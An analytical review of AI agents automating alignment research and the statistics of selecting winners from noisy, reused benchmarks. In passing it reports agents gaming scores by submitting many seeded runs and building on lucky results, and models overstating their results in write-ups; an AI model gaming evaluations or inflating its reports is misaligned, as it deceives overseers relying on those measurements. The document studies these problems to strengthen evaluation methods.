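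The human participants, however, never saw a score. They submitted a written proposal, the research team carried it out, and they had no chance to revise it. This is a severe handicap when the overall score is a geometric mean, because if an idea leaves one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero once the researchers applied the capability gate. A person who had seen that result could have used smaller training steps or added ordinary data and tried again, as the agents did. Chen and colleagues accept this point and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. In the revised abstract, they call the human methods "one-shot".

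Anthropic reports a larger gap for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the headroom and the human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% averages the best variant from each of several searches, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The gap is much smaller when only the best method from each side is compared. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best deception method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

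Those two deception methods are also similar. Both train the model to give its own honest answers under pressure, and both include cases where the claim is true. The human method focuses on prompts where the model gave in, while the agent's method relies more on the matched pairs of true and false claims. The agents' advantage here seems to come more from having many chances to refine a similar idea than from having a better one. Such refinement is still valuable because it takes up much of a researcher's time.

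Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 that began without one, and the two groups reached similar scores. This agrees with their smaller test of different starting ideas on jailbreaks. The agents apparently did not need a person to choose among human ideas for them, but the ideas themselves may still have been useful, since both groups began by reading the same survey of published research, which is full of them.

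The AI judges also rated the human ideas as no more original than the agents' ideas. On a scale from 1 to 100, the agents' winning sycophancy method scored 39 for novelty and the human ideas scored 36. On power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. Adding the judge that blocked unsurprising proposals raised the winning methods' novelty scores to 64 and 66. However, in the Petri audits, the more novel sycophancy method barely improved behaviour compared with no training.

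### Training a stronger model

The small-model searches used a frontier model to improve much weaker ones. Developers will eventually want a current model to help align its stronger successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment-related data but missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

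Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. A Petri audit covering all ten faults determined its score. The researchers rejected any attempt that significantly worsened a fault, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

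The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Training for Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure overstates the agent's gain, because production training has to shape far more than ten behaviours and the checkpoint had already received some of the relevant training.

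The 65% and the 72% are also hard to compare directly, because the 65% is Sonnet 5's best result on the same audit it used to choose its data, while the released model's training presumably aimed at good behaviour more generally. An audit that Sonnet 5 had not optimised against might show a wider gap. The two models are also close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so this tested supervision of a model with similar capability.

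Even so, the result is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4. In April, the researchers tested whether a method found on a small model would carry over. In August, the agent searched on the model it was meant to improve, which Wen and colleagues had suggested might work better. One success and one failure on different tasks don't prove that it does, but they are consistent with the suggestion.

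Agents at other companies also train models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trained the company's smaller Luna model from a fairly vague prompt. This is evidence that agents can handle the work of training, but it provides little evidence of whether they can find better alignment methods, because such training covers much more than alignment.

### Research with a harder target

The alignment searches began with a lot of room for improvement. The August agents started from small models that visibly misbehaved, and the April agents had to beat a baseline of 0.23. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI with a much harder starting point, in which agents had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers then compared the agents' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization,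 a recent technique invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models tested had seen the paper that introduced the technique.

Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers corrected for slower training, apparently by copying techniques it already had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models made their results look better than they were when writing them up. Newer models that already knew about the human method scored higher but still did not match it, which suggests that carrying out a good idea was part of the difficulty.

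This test had a clear score, as the alignment searches did, so a clear score isn't enough for an automated search to succeed. The agents did well where carefully combining and tuning known techniques could still produce large gains, and badly where those gains had already been made. Alignment research may offer many more of these easier gains, but the August results come from models with plenty left to fix, so they can't show how long such gains will remain available.

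Agents have also done poorly when experts judged whole research projects. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), agents in CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, wrote papers on questions that human researchers had already worked on. Those researchers graded the papers and rejected them. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the research, and a second model with different software failed in similar ways.

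*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favourable result for one part of research, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. It set eight open-ended tasks, one of which involved making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carried it out. *TasteVal* measured efficiency by the computing time needed to reach a certain score. If the best human expert needs 20 hours on a chip and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient.

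Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. These were again tasks with a quick and reliable score. On four of them, the researchers hid the scoring rule from two older models, and the efficiency of both fell by roughly half. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the scoring rule, so it is unknown how much their efficiency would have fallen without it.

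Jaffe and Sherburn found no new component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified. The human submissions contained none either, so the result doesn't show that models can only refine existing techniques. About 72% of the human submissions combined published techniques, 20% followed an existing recipe, and the remaining 8% changed a technique structurally. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for either humans or models to invent a new component.

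All these results will age quickly. The April agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since been tested. METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot in which people worked with an AI model to make a training program run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which gives a rough idea of how much has changed. For now, though, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026.

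Jaffe and Sherburn also saw the models fall short of the experts in judging results. In the transcripts they read, the strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

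## Picking the best of many noisy scores

Knowing how much a score varies by chance matters more as the number of variants grows, because each new variant makes it more likely that at least one will score impressively by luck. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Its effect is easiest to calculate when researchers fix every variant before scoring any of them. The problem is already serious in that case, and it gets worse in real searches, where researchers choose later variants based on earlier scores.

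### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose a variant has no real effect, and a researcher tests it at the usual threshold of 5%, written $\alpha = 0.05$. The test produces a false positive with probability $\alpha$ and correctly finds nothing with probability $1 - \alpha$. If there are $N$ independent tests of useless variants, the probability that all of them find nothing is $(1-\alpha)^N$. The probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore

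$$\text{FWER} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^N$$

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that tries five ways to improve a classifier and tests each at the 5% significance level. If none of the five works, the agent has a 23% chance of reporting a discovery. With 14 tests the chance is about 50%, and with 150 it is 99.95%.

If 150 useless variants are tested on a benchmark of 200 items, and the untrained model and every variant have a true score of 50%, the standard error of each measured score is 3.5 points. A variant must then score about 5.8 points above 50% to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. On average, seven or eight of the 150 variants will pass. The highest of 150 independent scores is on average about 2.65 standard errors above the true score, so the top variant on the leaderboard will probably be a useless one with a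 score of about 59%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, is to test each variant at $\alpha/N$. The probability of at least one of several events can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so $N$ tests at $\alpha/N$ have a family-wise error rate of at most $\alpha$, even if the tests are not independent. In the example, the significance threshold falls to 0.05/150, or about 0.0003, and a variant has to beat 50% by about 12 points.

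This protection would make most alignment methods that help a little look like failures. A variant that truly adds eight points would pass the uncorrected test about three times in four, but the Bonferroni test only about one time in eight.

### Allowing a known share of mistakes

A team that plans to retest its candidates can accept a few false positives as long as most of the candidates are real. It can then control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results it declares positive. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

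Suppose a team has tested ten variants and wants a false discovery rate of at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold equal to its rank divided by ten, times 0.05. The five largest p-values are all 0.09 or higher, and the five smallest look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
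| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 |

The team then finds the last row whose p-value is no larger than its threshold, which is rank 4, and declares that variant and every variant above it positive. This includes rank 2, even though its p-value is above its own threshold. The team would accept only the first variant with a Bonferroni correction, and five variants with an uncorrected 5% test.

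The thresholds follow from the expected number of false positives, which is at most $Nt$ when a team tests $N$ variants at threshold $t$. If the team declares $k$ variants positive, false positives make up at most about $Nt/k$ of them, so keeping that share to 5% requires $t$ to be no larger than $0.05k/N$. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively correlated ones.

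The procedure needs all the p-values at once, but research agents finish their tests one after another. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* therefore proposes a sequential method called LORD. The software around the agent calculates the threshold for each new comparison, and the agent can't bypass it.

The share of positives that are false also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of variants that work. Suppose a search produces 1,600 variants, about as many as the August study, and 1 in 20 works. If each test has 80% power, meaning it detects a working variant 80% of the time, the tests find 64 of the 80 variants that work. They also pass 5% of the 1,520 that don't, which is 76. More than half of the 140 positives are then false, even though every test used the conventional 5% threshold. If half of the variants worked, there would be 640 true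 positives and only 40 false ones.

Nobody knows the base rate for alignment methods, and it probably changes during a search. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports a similar rate for language models rewriting their own instructions. On one task, at least 75% of first rewrites improved on a bare one-sentence instruction. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered performance. If alignment searches behave similarly, a positive result late in a run deserves more suspicion than the same result near the start.

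### How far the winning score overstates

Real variants differ in quality, so a high score reflects some mixture of merit and luck. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the variants' true effects and $e$ the standard deviation of the noise in their scores. If both follow the usual bell curve, then

$$\text{expected true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2} \times \text{measured lead}$$

where a variant's lead is its advantage over the average variant. With $s = 3$ points and $e = 3.5$, the fraction is about 0.42. The best of 150 variants will typically appear to lead the average by 12 points, and about five of those points will be real. Choosing that variant is still sensible, since it is probably well above average. The mistake would be to report its score as a measurement of how good it is. This is the winner's curse.

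Hu and Tang tested this arithmetic on real models. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the researchers compared the winner's lead over the other versions on the selection items with its lead on separate items. When 16 items decided the winner, only 1 to 51% of the lead carried over to the separate items. In complete runs, they also measured the gain from the first rewrite a model accepted, when no earlier decision had used the items. The selection items overstated this gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The formula predicted these averages fairly well but was off by several points in some individual settings.

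Enlarging the benchmark reduces the overstatement more reliably than testing fewer variants. In the example of useless variants, increasing the number of variants from 150 to 1,600 raises the average overstatement only from about 9 points to 12, while increasing the number of benchmark items from 200 to 800 halves it. The returns diminish because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, and reducing the overstatement to one point would take about 17,500 items.

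Public leaderboards show a smaller effect. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranking the models on each, and measuring how far each sample's winner exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result to the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points for the two models tied at 79.2%. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record during 2025 were smaller than this.

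The effect is smaller partly because the top models are few and similar. They tend to solve the same tasks, so an easy sample raises all their scores together and changes the ranking little. The same applies to a search in which nearly all the variants belong to one family. If all 150 variants in the earlier example share half of their noise variance, the best score overstates the truth by about 6.6 points instead of 9. About 20 independent variants would give the same expected overstatement, so the effective number of tests is about 20. Half is realistic, since the rewrites that Hu and Tang studied shared roughly that much of their noise.

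Bonferroni ignores this similarity between variants, so it is stricter than necessary for such a search. But the similarity also makes agreement between variants weaker evidence. If fifty near-identical variants all beat the untrained model on the same 200 items, those items may suit the whole family, and the fifty results provide little more evidence than one would.

### One training run, one program

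The calculations so far cover only the random variation from the choice of test items, but training adds random variation too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. A search that got the first score for one variant and the second for another would record a difference of 0.09 between two identical methods.

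Larger models can have this problem too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the fine-tuning seed of a 35-billion-parameter model shifted its accuracy more than any tested change to the data or recipe. Across the same three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but its rate of failing to state the answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. A team therefore has to measure seed noise separately for each behaviour it cares about. Even when the average is stable, the individual attacks that succeed can differ between copies of a model, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates.

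An idea's score also depends on the program an agent writes to test it, and another agent with the same idea would write a different program. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026, later extended) measured how much this matters. In the study, agents made 3,048 attempts on 31 small classification tasks, in which a model sorts rows of a table into categories. Each idea was a "card" that fixed a mechanism, such as a way to filter the input data, and left the remaining choices to the agent writing the program.

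In a prespecified secondary comparison, agents wrote five programs for each of four cards on 18 of the tasks. The researchers picked the card with the best average score and kept its best program. They then compared that program, on different data, with twelve new programs for the same card. They did this with two kinds of agent, one limited to a few model calls and one that worked in a longer session.

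| Gain over the baseline, in accuracy points | Limited agent | Longer session |
|---|---|---|
| The program they kept | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference (95% interval) | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |

The final data was not used to choose the program, so the program's gain on that data is fair evidence for reusing that program. It is much weaker evidence for the idea behind it, because the gain fell by more than half when an agent implemented the idea again.

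The result is less robust than the averages suggest. On the median task, the difference was only about 0.03 points for the limited agent and 0.02 for the longer session. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that a judge model considered faithful to the card, the difference for the longer session was 0.33 points, and leaving out one task reduced it to 0.01. In their four primary tests, they checked whether scoring several programs for each idea, or averaging their scores instead of taking the best, leads to better choices. None showed a clear difference. The tasks are also very different from fine-tuning a language model. Between 69% and 83% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds, so the researchers conclude that writing another program is usually a better use of time than running another seed. For language models, where seeds matter more, a team probably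 needs to do both.

An alignment team should at least be clear about whether it intends to use the winning agent's code or only its method. If it reruns the code on the same model, the code's score is relevant. If it reads the agent's paper and builds the method into its own training system, the new implementation's score will again depend partly on chance and may differ from the winning score.

### The August scores

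Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' reported score is the best of roughly 150 and therefore biased upwards. They don't estimate the bias, but a rough calculation gives an upper range. If a variant truly closes 60% of the headroom on each of three 200-item benchmarks with baselines of 0.5, the standard error of its overall score is about three percentage points of headroom. If all 150 variants were equally good and their noise independent, the best score would overstate the true value by about nine points. Since the variants differed in quality and many were similar, chance variation from the test items probably added less than that, though seed noise would add to the bias.

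So luck does not explain how deception variants came to close 82% of the headroom, but it could easily explain which of the leading variants finished first. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on four deception variants from different parts of the leaderboard. The variant near the bottom scored 8.1, where 10 is the worst, and one near the middle scored 5.4. The winner scored 5.7, which is no sign of better behaviour than the middle one. For prompt injection, the middle variant scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Noise at the top of the ranking would produce this pattern, but so would benchmarks that stop tracking behaviour beyond a certain point, and four variants for each of two faults are too few to tell which explanation is right.

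The comparison with human researchers also favors the agents. Each human idea was trained on three seeds, while an agent submitted one trained model per iteration and had about 150 chances to get a lucky score. This advantage hardly matters on jailbreaks, where the agents led by 57 points of headroom, but it matters more on sycophancy, where they led by 14.

### Failing to find harm

Noise causes a test for benefits to produce too many winners, but it causes a test for harm to miss harmful variants. The capability gate in the August study is a test for harm, and it triggers only when a variant's 95% interval lies entirely below the untrained model's interval.

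Suppose an untrained model follows 60% of 200 instruction prompts, and training truly reduces that to 50%. Each interval extends about seven points either side of the score, so a variant fails the gate only if its measured drop exceeds about 14 points. A variant with a true ten-point loss would pass more than three-quarters of the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that nothing was lost, and instruction-following did fall on all ten selected methods. Chen and colleagues accurately write that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

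Part of the weakness comes from the rule rather than the amount of data. Requiring two separate intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing the difference between the two scores. In this example, a test of the difference would need a drop of about ten points. A paired test would need a smaller drop, because both models answer the same 200 prompts and the prompts on which they agree add no noise to the comparison. If they disagree on a quarter of the prompts, a drop of about seven points is enough, with no extra computing.

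Even then, a non-significant drop shows only that the test could not distinguish the loss from zero. It is better to test whether the data rule out a loss large enough to matter. In a non-inferiority test, common in drug trials, researchers set the largest loss they would accept, say three points, and pass a variant only if its plausible losses are all smaller than that. This takes much more data. For a harmless variant to pass 80% of the time, the gate would need around 1,700 prompts with the paired comparison above, and about twice as many without pairing.

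Corrections for multiple comparisons don't help here and can make the problem worse. The Bonferroni correction makes it harder for any difference to count as statistically significant, so applying it to the capability tests would allow methods with even larger losses to pass.

Selection also makes pass/fail checks less reliable. When hundreds of variants score near a limit, some of those that narrowly pass will have done so through lucky measurement error. In the longer search on a 72-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues rejected variants that refused too many harmless requests, as rated by a judge on a scale from 1 to 10. The check compared the lower end of each variant's interval with a limit of 1.005, and the winner's was 1.004. In the search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the winner's lower end and the limit were both 1.024. Both lower ends are barely above the scale's minimum,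 but a search that pushes against a limit tends to select variants close to it, where measurement error is most likely to determine whether they pass.

### What the remedies cost

The most dependable remedy is to measure the winner again on data not used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias from a run's reported gain, even after many rounds of selection on the same 16 items. This took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. A single estimate was still typically off by almost six points, and they calculate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred fresh items.

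Retesting several finalists and reporting the best score reintroduces selection bias on a smaller scale. If five equally good finalists were each retested on 200 fresh items, the highest score would still overstate that finalist's quality by about four points. Chen and colleagues avoided this by not using the Petri audits to select a method.

Repeated seeds take more compute because each one requires a training run. At half an hour per run, three seeds for all 150 variants would take 225 chip-hours instead of 75. Running one seed for each variant and then five new seeds for only the top ten would add 25 to the original 75. The second plan is clearly a better use of compute, although it misses any good variant that scored badly by chance on its first run. Even that may take too much compute for larger models. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes an alignment method, sampled repeated answers from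 two trained models because retraining every model from several seeds was infeasible. The paper acknowledges that this measures a different source of variation.

Shrinkage needs no new data. A team estimates what share of the spread between scores is noise and reduces the winner's lead over the average by that share, as in the formula above. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared corrections of this general kind and found that aggressive ones can make a close winner look worse than it is. When the winner is far ahead, the uncorrected score is often the most accurate estimate. Shrinkage also can't correct an error that all the variants share.

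Two-stage testing follows a lenient first test with a second test on fresh data. In the earlier example, the first stage left 64 true positives and 76 false ones. If the team trains those 140 variants again and tests them on new items with the same power and threshold, about 51 of the true positives and four of the false ones will pass. False positives fall from 54% to about 7% of the variants that pass, and the second stage takes 140 more training runs instead of 1,600. However, the two stages together miss 29 of the 80 working variants, compared with 16 for the first stage alone.

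Stricter rules can also slow the search. Hu and Tang tried choosing a rewrite on half of the selection items and accepting it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items in total, complete runs using this rule ended 1.6 points lower on average than runs that kept whatever scored best, though the difference could be due to chance. Requiring statistical significance was worse on one task, where it lost 7 points of real improvement with a smaller model and 12 with a larger one.

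Every correction also depends on knowing how many attempts there were. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) warns that automated research systems can score many candidates on test data and report only the best result. Outsiders often can't check whether this happened. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 such systems and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. The August harness does well here because it posts every scored variant, not just the winners.

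Choices in the analysis count as attempts too. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told the first to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and the second to find no such link. Both succeeded with defensible methods, the first with a p-value of 0.0006 and the second with 0.855. A reader who saw only the first result would not know how many other analyses could have replaced it. But agents also make results easier to check, and Fa and Culjak propose that they spend their effort trying to refute a result before anyone publishes it.

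Chen and colleagues answer much of this well by presenting the search as a source of promising methods for people to refine. It then only needs to rank enough good variants near the top, which doesn't require accurate scores. The experiments by Hu and Tang support this view, since stricter acceptance rules did not improve the final result and sometimes made it worse. It seems sensible to use lenient rules during the search and strict tests on a few top candidates afterward.

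The reply works only if the later tests can detect losses as well as gains, which the August capability gate could not do reliably. The tests also need items that have not influenced the search, and items become less independent of it each time someone uses their results to decide what to try next.

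## Reusing one test set while the search learns from it

In the most extreme case that Wen and colleagues describe from the April experiment, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, submitted every version for scoring, used the best one to train the next generation of models, and then repeated the cycle. None of the researchers had predicted this. A retest on fresh items would show how much of the best score in any one round was luck, but here each round could build on the luck of the one before.

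This is adaptive reuse, which means choosing new variants based on earlier scores on a test set and then scoring them on the same set. The Bonferroni correction assumes that a researcher could have listed every variant before scoring any of them. That is impossible in an adaptive search, because the later variants depend on the test items. With a different 200 items, the early scores would have differed and the agent would have tried other variants. By the end of the search, the items are no longer an independent check on the winning variant, because they helped shape it.

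### How much worse it can get

For a variant chosen in advance, the probability that its score on $n$ items misses its true score by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For $N$ variants chosen in advance, the probability that any of the scores is that far off is at most $N$ times as large. If a team accepts a probability $\delta$ of this happening, the largest error it has to allow for is

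$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 150 fixed variants, 200 items and $\delta$ = 5%, the error bound is about 15 points. In an adaptive search, $N$ must count every variant the search might have reached. The 150th variant can depend on 149 earlier scores, and each score on 200 pass-or-fail items has 201 possible values, so $N$ could be as large as $201^{149}$. The error bound is then 141 points on a 100-point scale, so it guarantees nothing.

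This is a worst case, but part of it is easy to produce. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on tests with two possible answers per item. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps every submission that scored at least 50%, and then submits the majority answer for each item. With 150 random submissions on 200 items, the kept submissions are right about 52.7% of the time, and their majority vote scores about 68%. On new items it would score 50%. The best of the 150 random submissions would overstate its quality by about 9 points, so the majority vote roughly doubles the error with one more submission. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. An ordinary leaderboard showed a strong gain, but the combined submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

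An honest search can overfit the test set in the same way, so a rule against cheating won't remove the problem. An agent that combines the data filter from one high-scoring variant with the training objective from another is also combining whatever happened to score well. The effect should be weaker than in the attack, because real variants are not random answers and few of them are independent.

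### Giving the search less to learn from

Under the formula, a team can also keep the possible error small by keeping the test set's replies short. If all the replies that a search receives fit into $k$ bits, the search can reach at most $2^k$ variants. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this argument alongside one based on differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that hardly depend on any single record.

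Their reusable holdout method, Thresholdout, lets the researcher use a training set freely but access the holdout set only through a program. For each model, the program compares the average results on the two sets. If the averages are close, it confirms only that. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with a carefully chosen amount of random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

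Thresholdout is awkward for alignment searches because it assumes that the training and holdout sets come from the same source. A sycophancy variant may train on trivia questions with stock objections while the benchmark contains quite different conversations, so its average scores on the two would differ even without overfitting. A team could avoid this by splitting the benchmark into an open half and a closed half, but a 200-item benchmark would then have only 100 items in each.

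The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, needs no training score. It compares each submission with the best score so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With a margin of two points, the published score can improve at most about 50 times, however many submissions arrive, so the whole history of published scores has a short description. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard under the majority-vote attack grows with the square root of that number.

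Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on the competition site Kaggle through the Ladder, and got almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay is better evidence that the Ladder does no harm than that it helps. The Ladder's guarantee is too weak for small benchmarks. For 150 submissions on 200 items, the proof allows an error of nearly 60 points even with the best choice of margin.

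*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Five parallel agents that read one another's results are in effect one participant with five accounts, so they should share one Ladder and one best score. Otherwise, the benchmark would need to be about five times as large for the same accuracy.

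Capping submissions, as Kaggle does, seems simpler, but in the April experiment only a cap of about ten submissions across hundreds of hours suppressed cheating. Wen and colleagues give no data for this, so the threshold is rough. The finding is plausible, though, because a cap limits the number of replies but not how much each one reveals. Ten exact scores on a 200-item test can carry up to about 76 bits of information, while fifty replies of "better" or "not better", with at most seven of them "better", carry about 24.

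### One bit per submission

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested that second kind of feedback on AI research agents. An agent running on Claude Opus, which they call the explorer, repeatedly edits a training program, trains a model and submits it. The scoring program compares the model's validation score with the best so far and returns only "improved" or "not improved". The run ends after 50 submissions or seven improvements, limits that the researchers set beforehand.

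To bound the error, they count the possible sequences of replies. Once someone fixes the training data, the explorer's random choices and the replies, every model in the run follows without any further reference to the validation set. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The $j$-th improvement therefore depends only on which of the earlier submissions were improvements, and with $T$ submissions there are at most

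$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possibilities. For the first improvement that is 1, and for the seventh it is $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million. Putting these counts into the earlier formula, with the 5% risk divided equally among the seven improvements, gives the error that the researchers have to allow for:

| Validation items | First improvement | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±2.4 points | ±4.7 points |
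| 200 | ±12 points | ±24 points |

The first row comes from the paper. The errors in the second row are five times as large because 200 is a twenty-fifth of 5,000. Under this guarantee, a sycophancy variant that appears to hold firm on 70% of 200 items could have a true rate from 46% to 94%. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter guarantee for pass-or-fail scores, which nearly halves the error when accuracy is around 94% but barely changes it near 50%.

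Explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on unseen data as explorers with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets the researchers tried. These covered census records, simulated gene data, film reviews, two sets of pictures to classify, image generation, language modelling, and a reward model trained on human preferences between chat replies. On the five classification tasks, the gap between scores on validation and unseen data was at most 1.9 points, which is within the tighter bounds.

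Their explanation is that an agent mostly chooses among strategies that differ enough for a yes-or-no reply to tell them apart. That may be less true late in an alignment search, when nearly all variants belong to one family and differ only slightly. In the August harness, agents also used the separate benchmark scores to see which benchmark was limiting their progress. A yes-or-no reply for each benchmark would preserve some of that information while still hiding the scores.

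### Reproducing a result from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues also asked how much of a winning strategy depends on the validation set. Explorers with full numerical feedback searched for up to several hundred iterations. Each time one set a new best score, a second agent compressed its strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from only this description and the training data.

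If the fresh agent matches the original score, the strategy can't rely on much detail about the validation items, because that detail would not fit in the description. The fresh agent came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points tested. The three failures were all on image classification, and allowing 64-token descriptions did not reduce the number of failures. Fresh agents given a blank description only reached about the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions mattered. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 unusual settings still worked when its description was compressed to 16 tokens, but failed at eight, when the description lost the batch size and two details of the network.

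Such a match is evidence about the original strategy, but not a useful guarantee. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows so many 32-token messages that the formula permits an error of about 20 points on 5,000 items and 98 points on 200. Most of those messages would be gibberish, so the true risk is surely much smaller, but nobody has yet worked out how to count only the sensible ones.

The researchers then checked that the test can detect overfitting. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score by any means, and on several tasks made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Fresh agents, this time given 128-token descriptions, failed to reproduce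 the results of all 38 checkpoints, a sensitivity of 100%. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, a specificity of 91%.

These agents were overfitting about as blatantly as possible. If adaptive reuse added only three or four points to the winner's score in an alignment search, the winner would pass easily, because the test tolerates a 5% shortfall. The six false alarms also suggest that failures should be checked, since a fresh agent may have written a worse program for a sound idea, as the work by Ning and colleagues on repeated implementations suggests.

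Still, the test would take little compute to run on the August winners. The description "Preference-tune on the model's own firm versus caving replies, only questions it first got right, β 0.1" is roughly 32 tokens long, and retraining takes half an hour on one chip.

Both of Bertran and colleagues' methods assume that the agent can get information about the validation set only through the channel they control. That assumption fails if the agent's underlying model memorised the test items during training, or if the agent can search the web for a public benchmark, as the August agents could. One-bit feedback on a public benchmark would still slow overfitting, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

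### Counting every possible history

The one-bit bound limits the error of each score but does not show whether each accepted change was an improvement. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, address this with a method called REUSE. They define a false promotion as a change that the search keeps even though it does not improve true performance. Two familiar causes are picking the best of several candidates in a round and testing over many rounds. The third, which standard corrections ignore, is that later candidates adapt to earlier results on the same test items.

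REUSE compares each candidate with the current system on the same items and counts only the items where one passes and the other fails. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these items with a probability of at most one half. The p-value is therefore the probability that a fair coin, tossed once per item, lands heads at least as many times as the candidate won. A candidate that wins 15 of 20 such items has a p-value of 0.02 and would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level.

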